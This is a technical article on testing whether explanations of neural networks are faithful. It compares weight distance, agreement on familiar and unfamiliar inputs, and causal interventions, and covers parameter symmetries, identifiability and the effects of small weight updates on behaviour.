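# Weight Distance, Behavioral Agreement and Causal Intervention as Tests of Whether an Explanation of a Neural Network Is Faithful

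## What an explanation of a neural network claims, and four ways to test it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights step by step until the function turns inputs into useful outputs, such as a label for a photograph or probabilities for the next word in a text. When training stops, the weights determine the function completely. The usual notation is f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the list of all the weights.

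No programmer chooses these numbers one by one, and nobody can see from a list of several billion of them how the network gets from input to output. Interpretability research tries to explain how it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers already know every weight of a network, can compute its output for any input, and can repeat an experiment exactly or change the computation at any point. Biologists have much less access to the workings of a cell. But interpretability researchers still lack a description that a person can follow and use to predict what the network will do next.

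An explanation is a simpler object that someone offers as an account of how a particular network, the target network, computes its outputs. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that one could explain any prediction by writing out the full chain of functions behind it, but that this would not help a person understand the prediction. A useful explanation therefore has to leave something out, and someone has to check whether what remains still describes the network.

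There are four main ways to test an explanation of a neural network: measuring how close the explanation's weights are to the network's, comparing their outputs on familiar inputs, comparing their outputs on unfamiliar or altered inputs, and changing something inside the network to see whether the explanation predicts the result. These tests can give conflicting results, even for a network with four weights.

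### The forms an explanation takes

Some explanations are pieces of the target network. A circuit is a subset of its components and connections that, according to whoever proposes it, carries out one behavior. To see what the circuit does alone, researchers run the whole network and ablate everything else, which means removing a component or replacing its signal with zero, an average, or a value from another input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses averages and grades the result with a ratio:

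faithfulness of a circuit = (circuit's score − baseline) / (whole network's score − baseline)

Each score is an average over a dataset, and the baseline is the score with every component ablated. A circuit that matches the whole network's score has a faithfulness of 1. If the whole network scores 4, the circuit 3 and the baseline 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75.

Parameter decomposition also works with parts of the network itself. It splits θ into a sum of weight vectors, in the hope that each does one job. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) trains these vectors to add up to the original weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to a small language model and calls a decomposition with this property parameter-faithful.

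A replacement model is a more readable model trained to stand in for part of the target network. One prominent kind is the transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Earlier tools in the same family described the information in a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, whereas a transcoder models a computation. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) admits to having underrated how radical this change was when transcoders appeared in 2024. A transcoder may produce the right outputs through a different computation from the network's.

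An explanation can also be an algorithm in the ordinary sense. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use a task with two pairs of shapes, where the right answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes within each pair and then compares the two results. A network that learns the task may or may not use this algorithm, and Geiger and colleagues note that looking at its weights does not indicate whether it does.

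Feature rankings and stated reasons are looser kinds of explanation. A feature ranking scores the parts of an input by their importance for one output. For example, it can show which words made a review count as positive, or which entries on a loan form counted against the applicant. A stated reason is an explanation in plain language, often written by a language model about its own answer.

It is not obvious what would make explanations in these looser forms true. For example, an explanation might pick out the first "superb" in the review "Superb, just superb". A network will probably rate the review as positive if it is given only that word, but also if that word is deleted, because the other "superb" remains. The explanation is therefore right if it means that the word is enough for the verdict, but wrong if it means that the verdict depends on the word. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026)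 show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that established tests based on these two readings can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. They attribute the conflict to the explanations, whose form leaves their meaning open.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy

An explanation is faithful when it describes what the network computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Either can occur without the other. In their example, a judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation of the forecast. They think this combination may be the worst case, because the judge believes the explanation and acts on it.

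People's judgments therefore cannot test whether an explanation is faithful. Anyone who could judge whether an explanation matches the network would already understand the network and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out scoring explanations against the reasons a human would give, since the network may have reached its answer in another way. They do not accept better decisions by users as evidence either. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the network is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the network reached its answers.

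Faithfulness also does not depend on the network being right. If a network that reads chest scans relies on a hospital's stamp in the corner, a faithful explanation includes the stamp, even though it is a bad basis for a diagnosis. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) distinguish faithfulness (the explanation matches the model) from reliability (the model's predictions match the world). They argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model would not establish that the world works the way the model does, because a model can predict well without sharing the structure of what it predicts.

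The same argument applies to an explanation of a network, because a replacement model can predict the network's outputs perfectly without sharing its structure. Yet Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models give the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They left it to others to discuss whether this assumption is sound. Olah gives sorting as a counterexample, since many algorithms work differently but return the same sorted list.

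Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Behavioral faithfulness means that the explanation and the network give the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the explanation's intermediate values to closely match the network's activations at each layer, over a stated distribution of inputs. Olah uses the term mechanistic faithfulness, which others have adopted, for an explanation that carries out the same internal computation as the network. Olah's practical worry is that a different mechanism may agree with the network on familiar data but differ on other data. The gap between behavior and mechanism could be even wider for the reasons a model gives for its own answers. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) warns that a model could pass every test of its text and outputs even if the computation that writes the explanation never draws on the real cause of the answer.

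Jacovi and Goldberg expect any simplification to fail on some inputs, and they prefer to judge faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. Researchers can inspect a network's weights but can't directly see the process those weights produce, so they measure something else that they hope tracks it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that these proxy measures rest on different assumptions, may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and can give results that vary from task to task.

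### Four tests on a network with four weights

Olah takes the absolute value function as a test case because two neurons compute it exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU, a standard function in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron multiplies the input by an input weight, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by an output weight. Here the input weights are (1, −1) and the output weights are (1, 1), so θ = (1, −1, 1, 1). The first neuron contributes 3 at x = 3 and 0 at x = −3, while the second contributes 0 at x = 3 and 3 at x = −3.

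Now suppose there are four explanations of this network, three of which are other two-neuron networks. The swapped network has the same neurons in the opposite order, with input weights (−1, 1). In the rescaled network, the first neuron has an input weight of 10 and an output weight of 0.1, which cancel. The pruned network is missing the second output weight, so it computes only ReLU(x). The fourth explanation is the formula −x + 2 ReLU(x), which negates the input and adds twice the input's positive part.

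**Weight distance** is the ordinary length of the difference between two weight vectors, where θ′ stands for the explanation's weights:

‖θ − θ′‖ = square root of the sum of (θᵢ − θ′ᵢ)² over all weights i

The swapped network's weights differ from the original's by 2, −2, 0 and 0, so its distance is √8, or 2.83. The rescaled network has differences of 9 and 0.9 in size, so its distance is 9.04. The pruned network differs in one weight by 1, so its distance is 1. Researchers often divide the distance by the length of θ, which is 2 here. Braun and colleagues use the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences, which is 2 for the swapped network, 20.45 for the rescaled one and 0.25 for the pruned one.

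The formula has no weight distance because it is not a list of four weights in the same arrangement. Bushnaq and colleagues raise a similar problem with transcoders, whose functional form differs from the original model's, making it hard to relate them to the original weights. A distance of exactly zero would guarantee equal outputs on every input, since the two networks would have the same architecture and weights. Braun and colleagues stress that the reverse does not hold, because networks with different weights can also give equal outputs. For example, the swapped and rescaled networks both compute |x| without error, although their weights differ from the original's.

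**In-distribution disagreement** leaves the weights aside and compares outputs:

average of d( f(x; θ), g(x) ) over inputs x from D

Here g(x) is the output that the explanation gives for x, D is a distribution of inputs like those that went into building the explanation, and d measures how far apart two outputs are. For single numbers the absolute difference will do. A language model's output is a probability distribution over possible next words, or pieces of words, and for these the usual choice is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

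KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over outputs y of P(y) × log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The divergence is zero when P and Q are equal, and very large when Q gives almost no chance to something that P makes likely. If the network gives two words a probability of 0.5 each and the explanation gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51 with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q gives 0.37, so the order matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the full network for P and the circuit for Q.

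Suppose all four people built their accounts from inputs spread evenly between 0 and 4. On that range every account gives exactly x, as the network does, so the disagreement is 0 for all of them. Bushnaq and colleagues treat this kind of match as necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness.

**Off-distribution disagreement** uses the same formula but replaces D with another distribution, D′. If D′ spreads inputs evenly between −4 and 0, the pruned network always returns 0 while the true outputs average 2, so its disagreement is 2. The other accounts still have a disagreement of 0. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses terms from the philosophy of science to make the corresponding distinction between how well an explanation fits the data available when it was made and how well it does on later data.

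A close relative of this test starts from a particular input and alters it by a known rule a:

average of d( f(a(x); θ), g(a(x)) ) over inputs x from D

Suppose a flips the input's sign, changing 3 to −3. The network still outputs 3, but the pruned network outputs 0, so its prediction is wrong. Altered inputs are also suited to testing explanations that cannot run as programs, such as a model's stated reasons for its answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes showing an observer a model's answer, with and without its explanation, and checking whether the explanation helps the observer predict the model's output on a related question.

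Shanklin and colleagues discuss a similar measure for feature scores, called infidelity. The tester subtracts an amount I from the input, multiplies I by the feature's score to predict the drop in the output, and squares the difference between the predicted and actual drops. Suppose the input of the |x| network has a score of 1 at x = 3. Subtracting 1 gives an error of 0, because the output falls from 3 to 2, as predicted. Subtracting 6 gives a predicted drop of 6, but the output at −3 is still 3, so the squared error is 36. How faithful the score looks therefore depends on how much the tester subtracts.

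**Disagreement under intervention** brings in the inside of the network. An intervention sets an internal activation or a weight to a chosen value during a run. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a general form, which in plain notation is:

average of d( f(x; θ) under ω(i), g(x) under i ) over inputs x from D and interventions i from Π

The letter i stands for a change to some part of the explanation, and ω(i) is the corresponding change inside the network. Π is the rule for choosing which changes to try. Asiaee insists that Π be stated along with D, because mild and severe interventions test different claims. One widely used version of the test copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another, then counts how often the network and the algorithm agree. Geiger and colleagues point out that when the two inputs are the same, this reduces to just comparing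 outputs.

If we set ReLU(x) to zero at x = 3, the network outputs ReLU(−3), which is 0, but the formula predicts −x, which is −3. Over inputs between 0 and 4, this intervention makes the two differ by 2 on average, even though they agree on every input without the intervention. Between −4 and 0 they still agree, because ReLU(x) is already zero there.

A defender of the formula could reply that −x equals ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), so the −x term also contains the neuron, and removing it there too gives the right answer. The algebra is correct, but this reply gives up the idea that the network has a separate step that flips the sign. The defender could instead say that the formula was only meant to describe outputs. The intervention would not refute the formula in that case, but the formula would no longer explain how the network works.

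The correspondence ω matters for the other accounts too. In the swapped network, ReLU(x) is the second neuron. Zeroing the first neuron in both networks at x = 3 would give 0 from the target and 3 from the swapped copy, so a tester who ignored ω would wrongly reject a perfect account. The pruned network passes at x = 3 because its missing neuron would have contributed nothing there.

| Account | Weight distance | Average error, x from 0 to 4 | Average error, x from −4 to 0 | Output at x = 3 with ReLU(x) removed (target: 0) |
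|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped network | 2.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescaled network | 9.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pruned network | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Formula −x + 2 ReLU(x) | none | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The pruned network scores best of these explanations on weight distance, but it is the only one that ever gets an output wrong. The formula matches the network's output on every input, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish the two. Because the network has only four weights, anyone can see what went wrong in each case. Someone overseeing an AI system faces billions of weights and cannot try every input, so they need to know which test to trust when the tests disagree about an explanation.

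## Different weights that compute the same function

In the |x| example, two perfect copies of the original network were farther from it in weight distance than the pruned network, which gave wrong outputs for every negative input. Large networks have the same problem, because every ReLU network has infinitely many copies that compute the same function with different weights. We can construct these copies with a few lines of algebra.

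### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Take one hidden layer of a ReLU network. Neuron j receives the signals x from the layer below and computes

hⱼ = ReLU(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

where wⱼ is the list of its incoming weights and bⱼ is a constant, the bias. A neuron in the next layer then receives the sum

v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ

where the v's are outgoing weights. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If two neurons trade places and take their weights and biases with them, the list θ changes but the function does not. This is the permutation symmetry. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders, so a layer of only ten has 3,628,800.

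The scaling symmetry comes from the shape of ReLU. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), and therefore

(v/c) × ReLU(c w · x + c b) = v × ReLU(w · x + b)

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c doesn't change the function the network computes. The number c has to be positive, because ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z).

Reordering can move θ by at most twice its own length, since the reordered list is exactly as long as the original. That is still a lot. If the weights resemble independent random numbers with an average of zero, a thorough shuffle moves them by about 1.41 times their length, which is also the typical distance to an unrelated list of the same length. Rescaling has no upper limit at all. For one neuron, the squared distance is

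(c − 1)² (‖w‖² + b²) + (1 − 1/c)² ‖v‖²

and the first term grows without bound as c grows. With an incoming weight of 1, an outgoing weight of 1 and no bias, c = 1,000 gives a distance of 999. Dividing by the length of θ does not help, because that length stays the same whatever c is. Whatever threshold a tester chooses for "too far apart", some copy of the network exceeds it while giving the same output on every input. The copy even goes through the same steps, with one neuron's signal in different units.

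*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the symmetries of other kinds of layer by component. If a network uses tanh instead of ReLU, one can flip the signs of all the weights into and out of a neuron without changing the function. Two linear layers with no activation function between them have many more symmetries, because one can multiply the first by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse.

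Weight distance also fails to separate these harmless changes from real differences in mechanism. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, give several networks for the function min(0, max(x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂)). Here are two of them, each with two hidden layers of two neurons:

- Network A computes a = ReLU(x₁) and b = ReLU(x₂), then outputs ReLU(a − 2b − 1) − ReLU(a − b − 1).
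- Network B computes a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1), then outputs ReLU(a/2 − 3b/2 − 1/2) − ReLU(a/2 − b/2 − 1/2).

Networks A and B give the same output for every input. For example, both output −1 for x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. But A first processes each input separately, while B first computes a sum and a difference of the inputs. No reordering or rescaling turns one network into the other, so an account of A's first step would be false of B. The weight distance between A and B is 2.92, compared with 2.83 between the |x| network and its swapped copy, which work in the same way.

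### Nearly equal functions with no nearby weights

The realization map takes a list of weights θ to the function f(x; θ) that a network with those weights computes. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2020) proves that this map is continuous for any continuous activation function. This means that on a bounded set of inputs, a small enough change in the weights changes the outputs by as little as one likes.

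Petersen and colleagues then consider the opposite direction, asking whether every function very close to the target network's has at least one list of weights close to the target's weights. If so, the map is inverse stable. They prove that it is not, even though this definition allows for the symmetries by accepting any list of weights for the second function.

Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation*, adapt the proof into an explicit example with two neurons:

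g(x) = k ReLU(k x₁) − k ReLU(k x₁ − x₂/k²)

The target network's weights are all zero, so it always outputs 0. When both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the two ReLU terms receive almost the same number and nearly cancel, so g stays within 1/k of zero, or 0.01 for k = 100. But in the narrow band of inputs where the first neuron is on and the second is off, g has a slope of k², or 10,000. The slope of a two-neuron network is a sum of at most two products of an incoming and an outgoing weight, so one of those products must be at least 5,000, and one of its weights must be at least 70 in magnitude. This holds for every two-neuron network that computes g, so all of them are far from the all-zero network, and they get further from it as k grows, even though g's outputs approach zero.

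The general theorem works the same way. A network's function can be no steeper than a constant times a power of the network's largest weight, so a function with very steep parts needs large weights even if it is zero for nearly all inputs. The theorem holds for all the usual activation functions if the first hidden layer has at least three neurons.

It is debatable whether the large distance is misleading in this example. A network that outputs zero because it has no active parts differs from one in which two huge signals almost cancel. Replacing the second neuron in g with k ReLU(k x₁) makes the cancellation exact, and when k = 100 the resulting network computes the zero function with weights only 0.0001 away from g's. Those weights, however, are not a reordered or rescaled version of the target's. The theorem does rule out inferring similar weights from similar outputs. Petersen and colleagues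 point out that a network in training can reach a very small error while its weights are still far from the best ones. The same could happen to an explanation trained to imitate a target's outputs.

Since the counterexample depends on steep slopes, Berner and colleagues try comparing gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each input. They define the distance between two functions as the largest gap between their gradients at any input. This measure excludes g, but they find other failures. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights (5, 0) and an outgoing weight of 0, so it contributes nothing. The function 0.001 × ReLU(x₂) is only 0.001 from zero by this measure. But to compute it, the neuron must depend on x₂ alone, so its first incoming weight has to move from 5 to 0. A second failure involves two neurons that both compute ReLU(x₁). Adding a tiny amount of ReLU(x₂) to the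 function requires one of them to switch entirely to x₂, while the other supplies the whole ReLU(x₁) term. Neurons with exactly opposite incoming weights cause further failures.

Their partial repair excludes all these cases. It applies to networks with one hidden layer and no biases that meet three conditions:

- For each neuron, the largest incoming weight and the largest outgoing weight are equal in size.
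- No two neurons have incoming weights that point in the same direction.
- The last two incoming weights of every neuron are positive, so that no two neurons can point in opposite directions.

For a network Γ of this kind, and any function g that some other network of this kind computes, there is a list of weights Φ for g, also of this kind, such that

largest difference between a weight in Φ and in Γ ≤ 4 × √(largest gradient gap)

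A gradient gap of 0.0001 thus guarantees weights within 0.04. The first two conditions do not reduce the range of functions that the networks can compute. The third does, but adding two inputs, fixed at 1 and −1, and one neuron makes up for the loss. A more serious restriction is that the guarantee covers only networks with one hidden layer. Berner and colleagues do not settle the question for deep networks, where each ReLU neuron can discard half of what it receives from the layer below, which creates new ways for the guarantee to fail. A tester would also need to know the gradient gap over all inputs, because a sample could easily miss a sliver like the one in g.

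### When the function fixes the weights

The results so far have favored comparing outputs over comparing weights, but some networks have far less freedom to change their weights without changing their function. A network's weights are identifiable if the only other weights that compute the same function in the same architecture are reordered and rescaled versions of them. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, prove that identifiable weights exist whenever no layer is narrower than the input. In May 2026, Grillo and Montúfar removed most of that restriction by proving that every fully connected ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers have at least two neurons each has an open set of identifiable weights, meaning that sufficiently small changes to these weights leave them identifiable.

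The proof uses the creases in a ReLU network's function. The function consists of flat pieces, and each crease between two pieces marks the inputs where some neuron switches on or off. With two inputs, the crease of a first-layer neuron is a straight line. The crease of a second-layer neuron bends where it crosses a first-layer crease, because the signal reaching the second neuron changes slope there, so the bends show which neuron comes first. If all the creases are visible in the output and those of neighboring layers cross, an earlier procedure by Rolnick and Kording can recover the weights from the function, except for some signs in the last hidden layer. Grillo and Montúfar construct networks with these properties in every architecture that the theorem covers, determine the remaining signs, and show that the properties survive small changes. They then exclude the few functions that weights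 with special coincidences, like those in networks A and B above, could also produce.

If a network is in the identifiable set, any explanation with the same architecture and the same outputs on every input would have to contain the same neurons, so perfect agreement in behavior would establish agreement in mechanism. The theorem does not determine whether a particular trained network belongs to the set, and Grillo and Montúfar list the size of the set as an open question. Grigsby and colleagues estimated how often randomly initialized networks have no symmetries beyond the two standard ones. Their results suggest that this probability falls toward zero as networks get deeper and rises toward one as the layers and the input get wider together. Training might raise or lower this probability.

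Some of the additional freedom comes from parts that do nothing. If a neuron never switches on, small changes to its incoming weights have no effect. If two neurons in neighboring layers are never on at the same time, the weight between them can vary without changing the function. Grillo and Montúfar show that removing superfluous neurons does not always remove the freedom. They construct minimal networks whose weights can still vary continuously while the function stays the same. A network is minimal if no other network computes the same function with fewer neurons in some layer and no more in any other. The construction requires at least two hidden layers, at least two neurons in every layer including the output, and at least four in the last hidden layer.

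Two neurons in that last hidden layer are always on, so ReLU never changes their signals. Suppose they carry p and q, and two outputs use these signals. If the first neuron carried p + 0.1q instead, the next layer could recover p by subtracting a tenth of the second signal, and the outputs would be the same. Any other small number would work in place of 0.1. Accurate descriptions of "the first neuron" could therefore differ between two networks that always behave the same, but a description of the pair as a whole would fit both.

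### Agreement on every input and agreement on a sample

Identifiability assumes that two networks agree on every possible input, which nobody can confirm by running them. Agreement on a finite sample constrains the weights much less. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output has 25 weights, counting biases. Each of the six hidden neurons can be rescaled without changing the function, so small changes to the weights can alter the function in at most 19 independent ways. Grillo and Montúfar prove that networks of this shape reach that maximum. Ten test inputs impose at most ten constraints, so there are typically at least nine independent ways to change the function that leave all ten outputs the same.

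Testing more inputs of the same kind may not help. The pruned |x| network, for example, matches its target on every input from 0 to 4. A neuron that computes ReLU(x − 5) would output 0 throughout that range, so its outgoing weight could be 1 or 1,000,000 without changing any of the network's outputs there. Zhao and colleagues distinguish strict symmetries, which preserve outputs on all inputs, from a looser kind that preserves them on only some of the data.

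Tests of explanations also usually accept a small error, and the function g shows what such an error can conceal. For these reasons, a tester whose explanation matches the target on a benchmark cannot use the identifiability theorem to conclude that the two share a mechanism.

### Aligning neurons before measuring

One can undo the symmetries before measuring distance. To undo scaling, one can rescale each neuron's incoming weights to a standard length and adjust its outgoing weights to compensate. The rescaled |x| network then has a distance of zero from the original. Undoing permutation takes more work because it requires matching the neurons in one network to those in the other.

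*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) proposes a way to compare two ReLU networks with the same architecture. After normalizing the weights, the procedure runs both networks on a sample of inputs and records which inputs activate each neuron. Two neurons are similar if mostly the same inputs activate them. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then finds the pairing of neurons with the smallest total mismatch. For n neurons, its running time grows as n³, whereas trying every pairing would mean checking n! of them.

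Grigsby and colleagues note that networks trained on the same data from different starting points end up with very different weights, although they compute similar functions. They cite work suggesting that these networks may be close after reordering their neurons. Some of that work shows that, after reordering, performance drops little along the straight line between the two networks' weights. This is good evidence that reordering accounts for much of the raw distance, but weaker evidence that the networks share a mechanism, because performance is a measure of outputs.

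Alignment also has drawbacks. Kutomanov sees instability as the main weakness of existing ways to order neurons. For example, if one sorts neurons by the size of a weight, two neurons with weights of 1.00 and 1.01 will trade places after a tiny change, and the measured distance will jump. Matching neurons by their activity avoids this problem but makes the result depend on a sample of inputs, and weight distance was attractive mainly because it did not depend on one. For example, ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(x + 2) are both on for every positive input, so they have the same on/off pattern on any sample of positive inputs.

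Even a perfect pairing removes only the two standard symmetries. It would not make the networks that carry p and p + 0.1q match, and it would leave g as far from the all-zero network as before. A distance of zero after alignment proves that two networks compute the same thing in the same way, but a large distance could come from a poor match, leftover redundancy or a real difference in mechanism. This problem is smallest for an explanation made by editing the target's own weights, because each neuron keeps its place and scale. It is greatest for a replacement model with a different architecture, whose neurons may have no counterparts in the target.

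### How much carries over to transformers

Most language models are transformers, which alternate layers of ordinary neurons with attention layers. Permutation symmetry still holds for the ordinary neurons, because it only requires the neurons in a layer to share the same activation function. Scaling symmetry is exact for ReLU but fails for the smooth activation functions that many language models use instead.

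Attention layers have much more freedom. An attention head decides how much one position in a text should draw on another. It multiplies the first position's activations by a matrix W_Q to get a query, multiplies the second's by a matrix W_K to get a key, and scores the pair by the product of the two. Zhao and colleagues show that one can replace W_Q with W_Q g⁻¹ and W_K with W_K gᵀ, where g is any invertible matrix of the right size and gᵀ is its transpose. The scores depend only on

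(W_Q g⁻¹)(W_K gᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q g⁻¹ g W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

so g drops out. If queries and keys have 64 entries, g contains 4,096 numbers that one can vary freely, for each head. A layer of 64 ReLU neurons has only 64 free scales.

A tester can handle this symmetry without a search by comparing the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, which is the same for every g, instead of comparing W_Q and W_K separately. This covers only the scores of a basic attention head. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, which restricts g to matrices that commute with the rotations. The tester would still have to match heads with heads and neurons with neurons. The theorem on identifiable weights does not apply here because it concerns fully connected ReLU networks. Grillo and Montúfar describe the classification of transformer symmetries as work that has only recently begun.

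## Small weight differences that change behavior a great deal

Two networks with very different weights can behave identically because of symmetries, but training can also change a network's behavior sharply while barely moving its weights. This is consistent with continuity, which guarantees only that a small enough change in the weights leaves the outputs nearly the same. For a deep network, that change may have to be tiny.

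### Worst-case bounds

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, quote an existing bound for fully connected ReLU networks. If a network has L layers with at most W neurons each, its weight matrices have a norm of at most R, and no entry of the input x is larger than m, then

total change in the outputs ≤ (W m + 1) × W × L² × R^(L−1) × (largest change in any weight)

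For 10 layers of 1,000 neurons, with R = 2 and m = 1, the multiplier is about 51 billion. If no weight changes by more than 0.001, the bound guarantees only that the outputs change by less than 51 million. Actual changes are usually far smaller, because the bound covers the worst possible direction.

Rescaling neurons can also make this bound arbitrarily loose, so Gonon and colleagues measure distance over paths instead of individual weights. A path runs from an input to an output through one neuron in each layer, and its value is the product of the weights along it. The |x| network has two paths, with values 1 and −1. The rescaled copy has the same path values, since 10 × 0.1 = 1, so its path distance from the original is zero. The pruned network has path values 1 and 0, so its path distance from the original is 1.

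Gonon and colleagues prove that, as long as no weight changes sign, the two networks' outputs differ by at most the path distance times the size of the largest input entry (or times 1, if that is larger). This bound can be exact for one input and far too high for another. For the pruned network, it is 3 at both x = −3 and x = 3, but the outputs differ by 3 at x = −3 and are equal at x = 3. The bound does not cover attention, so it does not apply to transformers.

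### The KL divergence after a small weight change

One can get a better estimate by averaging over real text and taking the direction of the change into account. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score, its logit, and turns the logits into probabilities p. Suppose we add αΔ to the weights, where Δ is a direction and α is a small number. Each logit then changes by about αu, where u is the rate at which that token's logit changes along Δ. The new probabilities are

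q = p × exp(αu) / E[exp(αu)]

where E is the average over tokens under the old probabilities. Substituting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(q ‖ p) = α E_q[u] − log E[exp(αu)]

where E_q is the average under the new probabilities. For small α, the two terms expand to

α E_q[u] = α E[u] + α² Var(u) + …

log E[exp(αu)] = α E[u] + ½ α² Var(u) + …

Subtracting them leaves

KL(q ‖ p) ≈ ½ α² Var(u)

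with an error of order α³. The terms in α cancel because the divergence is never negative and is zero when the weights do not change. It therefore has a minimum there, as *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes, and its slope is zero. Swapping p and q gives the same leading term.

Suppose two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each. Raising one logit by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.005. Raising both by 0.1 gives zero, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. If the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the first change would give only 0.0002.

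Var(u) equals ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, with one row and one column per weight. Take a model with two weights whose F has 100 and 0.01 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Moving the first weight by 0.01 gives a divergence of 0.005. Moving the second by the same amount gives a divergence 10,000 times smaller, 0.0000005.

The formula works only for small changes. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips* measured the divergence caused by rounding a model's weights to save memory. The median divergence was 0.0009 at 8 bits per weight, 0.34 at 3 bits, and 8 to 18 at 2 bits. The formula's predictions also got worse for the largest random changes to the weights.

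### Leverage

Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, used this formula in October 2026 to compare training updates with random changes. The relative size of an update Δ to a model with weights θ₀ is r = ‖Δ‖/‖θ₀‖. The update's leverage is

leverage = (KL / r² for the update) / (average KL / r² for random directions)

A leverage of 1 means the update affects the outputs as much as a random change of the same size would. In the two-weight example, random directions have an average Fisher value of about 50, so moving the first weight has a leverage of 2 and moving the second, 0.0002. With billions of weights, leverage can be much larger.

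Shiromani averaged the divergence over about 51,000 tokens of web, chat, math and code text. The method computes u directly, without changing any weights. Changing the weights slightly and measuring the divergence is less reliable, because rounding errors keep the measured value above about 0.00000003. Dividing that by a tiny r² can make an update look up to 72 times more consequential than it is.

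The updates came from models whose developers released checkpoints between training stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program verifies as correct. The last column below is r times the square root of the leverage, which is the size of a random change with the same estimated divergence.

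| Update | Relative size r | Leverage | Equivalent random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, late pretraining | 0.383 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Olmo-3-7B Instruct, SFT | 0.162 | 5.7 | 0.39 |
| Olmo-3-7B Instruct, DPO | 0.00088 | 6,165 | 0.07 |
| Olmo-3-7B Instruct, RLVR | 0.00108 | 665 | 0.03 |
| OLMo-2-1B, DPO | 0.00085 | 1,452 | 0.03 |
| Zephyr-7B, DPO | 0.00140 | 378 | 0.03 |
| Tülu-3-8B, DPO | 0.00084 | 22,570 | 0.13 |

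The DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B moved the weight vector by less than a thousandth of its length, but it changed the outputs 1,452 times as much as a random change of that size. Most of this effect depends on how the individual weight changes combine. When Shiromani kept the size of every weight's change and randomized only the signs, the update stayed exactly the same distance from the starting model, but its effect fell by a factor of about 1,000.

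Leverage is an effect per unit of squared distance, and pretraining and SFT cover far more distance than DPO. The figures therefore do not show that DPO changes behavior more than those stages do. By the estimate in the last column, SFT had a larger total effect on Olmo-3 than DPO did. These estimates are rough, because each stage starts from a different checkpoint and the formula is unreliable for large changes. In another of Shiromani's experiments, the actual divergence for the two largest updates (sizes 0.12 and 0.16) was 1.2 to 2.1 times the estimate.

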